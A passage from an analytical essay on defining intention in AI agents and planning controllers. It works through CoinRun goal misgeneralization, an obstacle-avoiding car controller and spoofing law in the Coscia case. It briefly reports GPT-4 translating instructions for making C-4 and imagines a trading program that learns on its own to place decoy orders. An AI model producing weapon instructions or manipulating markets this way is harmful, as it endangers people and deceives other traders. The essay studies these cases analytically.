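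Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

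Ward and colleagues judge that the first agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it kept heading for the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. They judge that an agent trained on varied levels did intend to get it, because it stopped heading for the end in the same situation. Counting coins would have been much less informative. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

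The evidence about the first agent is weaker than the definition requires. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, so they showed only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. Putting a coin in the agent's path also doesn't quite guarantee that the agent will get the coin whatever it does.

These agents don't compute plans. A network takes in the picture on the screen and returns an action. If the second agent intends to get the coin, this kind of intention doesn't require a plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes a similar point about a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which doesn't mention planning. Under that definition, someone intends a result if she wants it, believes her act might cause it, and acts because of that belief. But the paper also doubts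 whether an agent without a model of the world can have such a belief. If it can't, the subjective version has a problem too.

The test is reliable only if guaranteeing the outcome leaves the agent's goals and other beliefs unchanged. An experiment with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, shows how this condition can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make the explosive, since it changed its behaviour once told that he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that naming it made avoiding harm more important to the model than being helpful.

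### Does the car intend to pass on the right?

In the obstacle example, passing on the left costs 10 + e and passing on the right costs 10 − e. At step 1, e is 0.2, so the left would cost 10.2 and the right 9.8, and the controller plans to drive straight and then pass on the right. Suppose starting to swerve too early adds 1 to the cost.

In the first case, the decision is the next action. The car drives straight, and its alternatives are to start swerving right or left. Guaranteeing that it will pass on the right leaves the cost of an early right swerve at 10.8 and lowers the cost of an early left swerve from 11.2 to 10.8. Both are still worse than driving straight, which costs 9.8, so the car doesn't drive straight with the intention of passing on the right. It does intend to stay in the centre of the lane for one more step, since guaranteeing that would lower the cost of an early right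 swerve to 9.8, the same as driving straight.

Now suppose the decision is the whole plan. One alternative is to drive straight and then swerve left, at a cost of 10.2. If a barrier were certain to deflect the car to the right anyway, the cost of this alternative would be 9.8, the same as that of the plan the controller chose. The car therefore intends to pass on the right.

The car and its movement are the same in both answers. The table extends the answers through step 4, where the car has to swerve and measures e = −0.05.

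| Step | Current plan | Side it intends, if the decision is the next action | Side it intends, if the decision is the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight, then right | neither | right |
| 2 | straight, then left | neither | left |
| 3 | straight, then right | neither | right |
| 4 | swerve left | left | left |

If the decision is the whole plan, the car changes its intention three times, but if the decision is only the next action, the car has no intention about which side to pass on until it swerves. The car's intention also depends on the reference set, as it did for the man choosing a job. If the only alternative to the plan at step 1 were another plan that also passed on the right but swerved earlier, the car wouldn't intend to pass on the right under either reading.

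The controller with the switching penalty gives a more surprising result. At step 4, it has "right" in memory, so passing on the right has a cost of 10.05, while planning to pass on the left has a cost of 9.95 plus a penalty of 0.25. The car goes right. Without the penalty, going left would be better, so by Ward and colleagues' definition the car intends to avoid changing its plan. It doesn't intend to pass on the right, because if it planned to go left and a barrier deflected it to the right, the cost would be 10.05 plus the penalty, which is worse than keeping to its plan. For Bratman, someone who keeps to an earlier decision still intends to do what she decided. Ward and colleagues' definition instead treats her consistency as one more thing she values.

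### Several decisions

Ward and colleagues limit their definition to models with a single decision and leave models with several to future work. They point out that a single decision can represent the choice of a policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note in a footnote that their framework would not change if agents performed sequences of actions determined by a strategy. Both groups are right about the mathematics, but they assume that someone has already settled what the agent is deciding.

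A controller that replans at every step faces a new problem each time. Its decision could be the next command, the whole sequence of commands, the side on which to pass or the rule it follows throughout. The definition works for any of these, but the answer can depend on which one is used, as the obstacle example shows. The definition therefore replaces the choice among stored plans with a choice about what counts as the decision.

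If we read the car's intention off its solver, the intention seems to depend on how the program is written. An MPC solver searches over all the commands together, so its decision is the whole sequence. Another program could work backwards from the horizon, as in the two-step example, store the best first command for every state and then look it up. It would send the same commands to the wheels, but at each step it would choose only the next action. On this reading, the first car intends to pass on the right at step 1 and the second doesn't, even though they drive identically.

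Some philosophers accept that intention depends on the decision in this way. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) build on Beddor and Goldstein's view that an intention answers a question about what to do. They represent the question as a set of options, and an agent can intend only what those options distinguish. For example, someone might consider getting to the railway station by bus, by tram or on foot. The bus and the tram leave from the same place, so she might go there intending to take one or the other without settling which.

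The car at step 1 behaves as if it had a similar intention, to drive straight and then go round the obstacle on either side. But a solver always returns a complete plan, so the controller can't leave the side open. A person can usually say which options she is considering, and her answer is evidence about her state of mind. For the controller, the next command and the complete plan are equally good descriptions of what it is choosing, so the theory explains why the verdict changes but not which description to use.

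*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, looks for evidence of intention in sequential decisions by examining the whole policy. It models the agent's task as a Markov decision process and treats an intention as eventually reaching some goal state, with no time limit. For the car, the goal could be any state beyond the obstacle, or only the states reached by passing it on the right. A policy that chooses the side at the last moment always reaches the first goal but only sometimes the second.

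### Beliefs that end at the horizon

The subjective version relies on what the agent believes, but a planner's model can be wrong about the planner itself. In the two-step example, the controller's plan would leave the car 0.2 from the centre of the lane, at a cost of 1.6. Applying the first command and then doing nothing would cost 1.68. If the car were guaranteed to end up at 0.2, this alternative would cost 1.56, less than the plan, so the car intends to be at 0.2 after two steps.

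In fact, it will be at 0.16, because it will replan after the first command. The model includes the planned commands but doesn't account for the controller replacing them. Ward and colleagues' proof that an agent's decision causes whatever it intends holds only inside the agent's model, so it doesn't rule out this mismatch. Similarly, at step 1 of the obstacle example, the car can intend to pass on the right through a plan that doesn't affect which side it passes on.

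A model that ends at the horizon also leaves out most of what people would ask about. The cart looks ten seconds ahead, and the loading bay may be a minute away. The cart's terminal cost might penalize its distance from the bay at the end of those ten seconds. Under the definition, the cart could then intend to be 15 metres nearer the bay in ten seconds, but it could not intend to reach the bay, because no variable in its model represents getting there. It would acquire the intention to arrive as it came within ten seconds of the bay, without any change in its program or destination.

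An engineer could avoid this by using her own model of the cart, in which it keeps replanning until it reaches the bay. The behavioural version does something similar, since it uses a model of the real environment. But then the intention no longer depends on the cart's beliefs, and the proof that the two versions agree doesn't apply to a controller whose short horizon leads it to choose a suboptimal policy.

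The choice of beliefs also affects which side effects count as intended. Ashton extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover cases like a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die. On Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, either overall or supposing that the agent gets the result it intends. The second condition covers a bomb that will probably fail to explode. Suppose that passing on the right will splash someone waiting at the roadside, and that the threshold is 90 per cent. Under the car's plan at step 1, the splash is certain, so the car obliquely intends it. An engineer who knows that the car will measure e again before it swerves might put the probability at only 60 per cent. Passing on the right would still make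 the splash certain, but in her model the plan at step 1 doesn't affect which side the car passes on, so the car doesn't yet intend to pass on the right. It intends only to stay in the centre of the lane for one more step, and the splash is still only 60 per cent likely if it does, so with her beliefs the car doesn't obliquely intend the splash.

### Making the policy or the objective the unit

The strongest reply to these difficulties is that we should examine the policy as the decision, because the controller follows one rule however often its plans change. Ward and colleagues' definition then applies without changes. We can follow the policy past the horizon, and two programs that always send the same commands get the same intentions.

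Suppose that, at step 4, e is equally likely to be −0.05 or 0.05. The controller passes on the side with the lower cost, which is 9.95 in both cases. A car that always passed on the right would have a cost of 10.05 in the first case and 9.95 in the second, an average of 10. If we guarantee that this car will pass on the left when e is −0.05, its average cost falls to 9.95. The controller therefore intends to pass on the left when e is −0.05. Comparing it with a car that always passes on the left shows that it intends to pass on the right when e is 0.05. Its intentions depend on e, just as the spy's depend on where the mines are.

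When an agent has no single objective, the policy is a better choice for the intention than the objective, because the policy determines what the agent does. The objective explains why the policy is worth following, and it is easy to identify when engineers have written the cost function, but a trained agent may not have just one. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. The second network gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So the game's reward, the network's estimates and the agent's behaviour pointed to three different goals.

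Even a clear objective may be too general to be useful. "Reach the loading bay quickly and safely" describes the cart's objective for the whole journey, but it doesn't help a pedestrian decide which side to stand on.

Ward and colleagues claim that their definition also captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy has committed its future decisions. But the car's policy commits it to dropping any plan as soon as another is slightly better. In this sense every program is committed to doing what it is programmed to do, even one that never keeps to a plan. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead defines an intention as something stored, with a target, a priority and a condition for how long it should remain in force. The car's current plan has no such condition, so it wouldn't qualify. A stored intention can also be dormant, and a test of the agent's present choice could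 miss it.

The drawback of making the policy the unit is that the car never intends a plan that it drops before acting on it. In the run where e turns out to be −0.05 at step 4, the policy already makes it true at step 1 that the car will intentionally pass on the left, even though its plan at that step is to pass on the right. This drawback is minor for a controller with no memory of its earlier plans, because the plan to pass on the right didn't affect anything.

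Treating the policy as the intention works much less well for people. Someone who decides at breakfast to go to the theatre and changes her mind at lunch did intend to go, and she may have turned down another invitation because of it. If we looked only at her policy, we would say she had intended all along to do whatever seemed best by the evening. The same objection applies to a machine whose temporary plans affect its later choices, such as the car with a stored side. We could include the stored side among the circumstances the policy responds to, but then we would again have to look inside the machine for something it had settled earlier.

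## A trading rule that asks whether an order was meant to be cancelled

American law forbids spoofing in commodity trading. The U.S. Code (2024) defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A bid is an order to buy, an offer is an order to sell, and execution happens when another trader accepts the order. A trader can go to prison for spoofing even if the intention lasted less than a second, whereas nobody is likely to be punished because a car planned to pass on the right and then passed on the left.

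Cancelling an order is legal and common. Michael Coscia, the defendant in the case described below, argued that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. Two traders could place identical orders and cancel them a second later, but only a trader who meant to cancel when placing the order would have broken the law. *Beyond the Present Fault Paradigm*, a work of criminal-law theory, separates offences about what someone is doing from offences about what she will do. Spoofing involves both, because the trader places the order now and means to cancel it later. If a planning program places the order, a court has to decide how to interpret the later steps of its plan.

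### The decoy orders in the Coscia case

According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), Coscia was the first trader convicted under this provision, and his appeal led to the first guidance on its scope from a federal appeals court. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes two programs he had commissioned and used for about ten weeks in 2011. When he wanted to sell, a program placed a small sell order slightly above the market price and much larger buy orders on the other side. The large orders made demand look strong, so the price rose and the small order traded. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million in total.

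The programs cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually some milliseconds), when someone had filled part of a large order, or when the small orders had traded in full.

Coscia said that his orders were real, since anyone could trade against them while they were open. The court upheld his conviction because a rational jury could infer from the evidence as a whole that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The evidence included the following:

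- The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", and that the design was meant to keep the large orders from being filled.
- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones.
- Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders.

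The percentages are only indirect evidence of what Coscia intended, because they measure what happened to his orders after he placed them. A cautious trader in a fast-moving market might also cancel nearly every order. Caution is less able to explain the difference between his small and large orders, because he placed both in the same market. The designer's testimony is stronger evidence still, because it describes the purpose the programs had before they placed any orders.

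### Lawful orders that a trader may cancel

Some lawful orders are set up from the start to be cancelled under certain conditions. The exchange cancels a fill-or-kill order, for example, unless it trades in full immediately. The Seventh Circuit held that traders design such orders to be executed under certain conditions, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid execution. Coscia argued that the only difference was between intending to fill an order in some circumstances and intending to cancel it in some circumstances. The court rejected this description and found that he had "the present intent to always cancel" the large orders.

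This distinction is hard to find in the wording of an instruction. "Cancel after 100 milliseconds if nobody has filled the order" could come from an honest program or from one of Coscia's. A few of his large orders traded, so "always" doesn't quite fit his results, but a person can intend to do something every time and occasionally fail.

The second of the three triggers is more revealing. It made Coscia's program withdraw a large order because someone had started to fill it, whereas a fill-or-kill order ends because nobody was ready to fill it. This isn't decisive by itself, since Coscia explained at trial that cancelling reduced his risk, and another trader might also want to stop after a partial fill. But it is hard to see why someone who wanted so few contracts would keep bidding for fifty or more.

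### Ashton's definition of ulterior intent

Lawyers call an intention to do something later, held while doing something else now, ulterior intent. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) tries to state legal concepts of this kind so that they could apply to a program. He holds that an agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions, and that this commitment is what separates an intention from a plan. In its 2022 form, his definition says that an agent has ulterior intent if it meets two conditions:

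1. It can foresee a later situation in which it would take a certain action with the intention of bringing about the result.
2. It is already committed to taking that action if the situation arises.

The first condition requires consistency over time. Ashton illustrates it with an example from the legal scholar Child, in which two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. When he fires, he won't know whether he is shooting at a person, so he won't have the intention that murder requires, and the earlier agreement can't count as that intention. If they agree instead that he should shoot even if he recognizes a person, they have conspired to murder.

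The second condition is difficult to apply to a program that keeps replanning. Like Ward and colleagues, Ashton suggests that a program with a fixed policy is arguably committed to whatever that policy would do. But almost any trading program would cancel an order in some situation it can foresee, such as a sudden fall in the price, and his definition doesn't require the situation to be likely. Programs that aren't spoofing would then also have an ulterior intent to cancel. Courts sometimes treat a conditional intention as enough. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence of a carjacker who said he would have killed the driver only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys. If the same approach applied to spoofing, a fill-or-kill order could be a crime.

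On the second reading, commitment means what Bratman meant by it, a plan's resistance to being reconsidered. A program that reconsiders everything each second has no such commitment, so it would never count as spoofing, however many decoy orders it placed. This reading therefore covers too few programs, while the first covers too many.

### Two programs with the same plan

An invented example shows what a better reading would have to detect. Two programs each place a large bid and replan every second. When they place their bids, they have the same current plan, which is to leave the bid open for three seconds and then cancel it if nobody has filled it.

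The buying program profits only by getting the contracts. It estimates that a filled bid would make $50 and that the chance of a fill within three seconds is 20 per cent, so its plan is worth $10. If it couldn't cancel an unfilled bid, leaving the bid open would cost it $2 on average, because someone might accept after the price had fallen.

The decoy program is trying to sell a few contracts it already holds. The large bid makes demand look stronger, which adds $20 to the proceeds of the sale. The program would lose $500 if someone filled the bid, and it estimates a 1 per cent chance of this within three seconds, so its plan has an expected value of $15. If it couldn't cancel the bid, the chance of it being filled would be 50 per cent.

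| Situation | Value of the buying program's bid | Value of the decoy program's bid |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | $10 | $15 |
| The program can't cancel | $8.40 | −$230 |
| Someone is certain to fill the bid within three seconds | $50 | −$480 |
| Nobody can fill the bid | $0 | $20 |

Both programs assign a value of zero to placing no bid. If an engineer disabled cancellation before the programs started planning, the buying program would still bid and the decoy program wouldn't. The buying program's plan allows for cancellation, but the decoy program's plan depends on it, so the cancellation three seconds later is part of the reason the decoy program bids.

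However, this comparison would also flag some honest traders. If leaving the bid open cost the buying program $20 instead of $2, the bid would be worth −$6 without the power to cancel, so the program wouldn't place it either. Firms that continually quote prices to buyers and sellers may well be in this position, since an old quote can lose them money when the market moves.

The last two rows of the table separate the programs more reliably. The buying program does best when a fill is certain and has no reason to bid when a fill is impossible. The decoy program does better when a fill is impossible than when it is certain. Like the counterfactual definitions, this comparison is a way to find the reason for a choice, but here the choice is whether to place the bid.

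The decoy program cancels the bid only to keep it from being filled, but the law normally treats a necessary means as intended. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though this was only a step towards his real aim.

### What a log of successive plans would prove

Suppose both programs record every plan, together with the probabilities and payoffs behind it. Courts don't have this kind of evidence about people. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended.

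A planned cancellation in the log would be weak evidence that the order was meant to be cancelled. The buying program might schedule the cancellation three seconds ahead each time it replans, first for second 3, then for second 4, then for second 5. The bid could still be open a minute later when someone fills it. Every plan would have contained a cancellation that the program never carried out, as Grüne's controller kept postponing its drift to the limit.

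A plan with no cancellation in it would prove just as little. Suppose the decoy program planned only one second ahead and used a single number to estimate the value of everything after that. For every bid, its log might read "hold", "hold", "hold" and then "cancel". If courts relied on the steps in the plan, a firm could protect itself by shortening its program's planning horizon.

The logs become more useful when the chance of a fill changes. Suppose a seller appears after one second, and both programs raise their estimate of a fill in the next second to 10 per cent. For the buying program, holding the bid for that second brings an expected profit of $5, so it waits. For the decoy program, holding the bid brings an expected loss of $50, more than the $20 it expects to make, so it cancels immediately. The programs had the same plan and received the same news, but revised the plan in opposite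 directions. If the log showed the decoy program cancelling when a fill became more likely, over thousands of bids, that would be strong evidence that it was bidding for contracts it was designed not to get. Coscia's partial-fill trigger produced the same behaviour through an explicit instruction.

A court would also have to look at the log entry made when the order was placed. Ashton insists that the intention at the time of the act is what matters. If the price drops after one second and the buying program cancels, its first entry still shows that it would have profited from a fill. If good news arrives and the decoy program keeps its bid, its first entry still shows that it placed the bid expecting to profit only if nobody filled it. The Seventh Circuit discusses an earlier ruling that rejected the theory that cancelled orders, "in hindsight, must never have been intended to be executed".

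The decoy program's willingness to keep the bid also shows that it isn't committed to cancelling in Bratman's sense. But its first entry shows that it would cancel an unfilled bid in nearly every situation it predicted, and that the bid was worth placing only because of this. That seems close enough to an intent to "always cancel". The evidence for that intent comes from the policy and the payoffs, and the line "cancel at second 3" in the plan adds almost nothing.

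Real programs may not keep such records. A trained network might choose orders without estimating how likely they are to be filled. Investigators could still run the network in a simulated market, vary the chance that orders are filled, and see whether it places fewer large orders when those orders are likely to be filled.

### Whose intention matters

The jury in Chicago had to decide what Coscia intended, and it could treat the design of his programs as evidence because he had asked for that design. Ashton describes another case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal also considered a person's state of mind, this time in a dispute about contracts between two trading programs. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when the program received no market data. Nine months later, a fault at Quoine's exchange led to trades at that price, about 250 times the going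 rate, and Quoine cancelled them. It argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted such a price was making a mistake.

The court reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the program. Nobody had shown that the programmer knew the price would only ever be accepted by mistake, so Quoine lost the argument.

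A program that replans every second can be deterministic too, even if its programmer can't predict any particular plan. If someone deliberately chose the decoy program's payoffs, looking to that person's intention would work reasonably well. But suppose a bank trains a program only to make money, and the program learns by trial and error that placing large bids and then cancelling them is profitable. Perhaps nobody at the bank intended any bid to be cancelled. The program can't be guilty of a crime because it isn't a legal person, and under the ordinary rules a person can't be guilty of helping with a crime that nobody committed.

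### Intent as a legal tool

Some lawyers think it is a mistake to look for the missing intention inside the machine. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that legal intent is "a normative tool for allocating responsibility" and has never been simply a report on someone's inner states. They give examples from several areas of law:

- In contract law, a man who said he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke still had to sell it, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.
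- In criminal law, courts infer intent from circumstances, and they can convict a company by combining what several employees knew.
- In the law of civil wrongs, a person can intend a harm without wanting it if she knows that it is substantially certain to follow.

They therefore ask whether the law has good reason to treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, rather than whether the program has intentions. They treat legal personhood as a separate question. In their view, an AI system's conduct can count as intentional while the people or companies behind it bear the responsibility, much as an employer can be liable for an employee's acts.

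The obvious objection is that this settles who is liable without establishing what the system intended. A court can combine the knowledge of five employees without showing that any one person knew all of it. The problem is especially awkward for spoofing, where intent makes an otherwise lawful order wrongful. If a program's intent is whatever justifies holding someone liable, the court can't use that intent to decide whether liability is justified.

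Gervais and Nay accept the first part of this objection but deny that it matters. They point out that the law has never required intent to originate in the system that displays it, since a company's intent always comes from somewhere else. They would treat behaviour as intentional if it is structured and predictable enough, and invites enough reliance from others, to justify doing so. They also look for evidence of intent in how a system behaves. In one experiment, they had an AI agent build a working server while files went missing and settings became corrupted, to test whether it would keep pursuing its goal. They say that such persistence can't settle whether machines really have intentions, but that courts already rely on similar signs when they judge people.

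This reply is convincing for contracts, where the other party needs to rely on what the program appears to offer, but less so for the two bidding programs. Both pursue a goal persistently and adapt to changes, so those signs can't show which one is spoofing. A court would still need to know whether the program stood to gain or lose if its order was filled.

Even so, the rule's purpose helps a court decide where to look. The Seventh Circuit describes spoofing as a way to move prices by creating an illusion of supply or demand. The buying program's bid reflects real demand even if the program cancels it three seconds later, because a trade at any moment before then would have served the program's goal. The decoy program's bid misleads other traders from the moment it appears, whether or not the program's current plan includes a cancellation.
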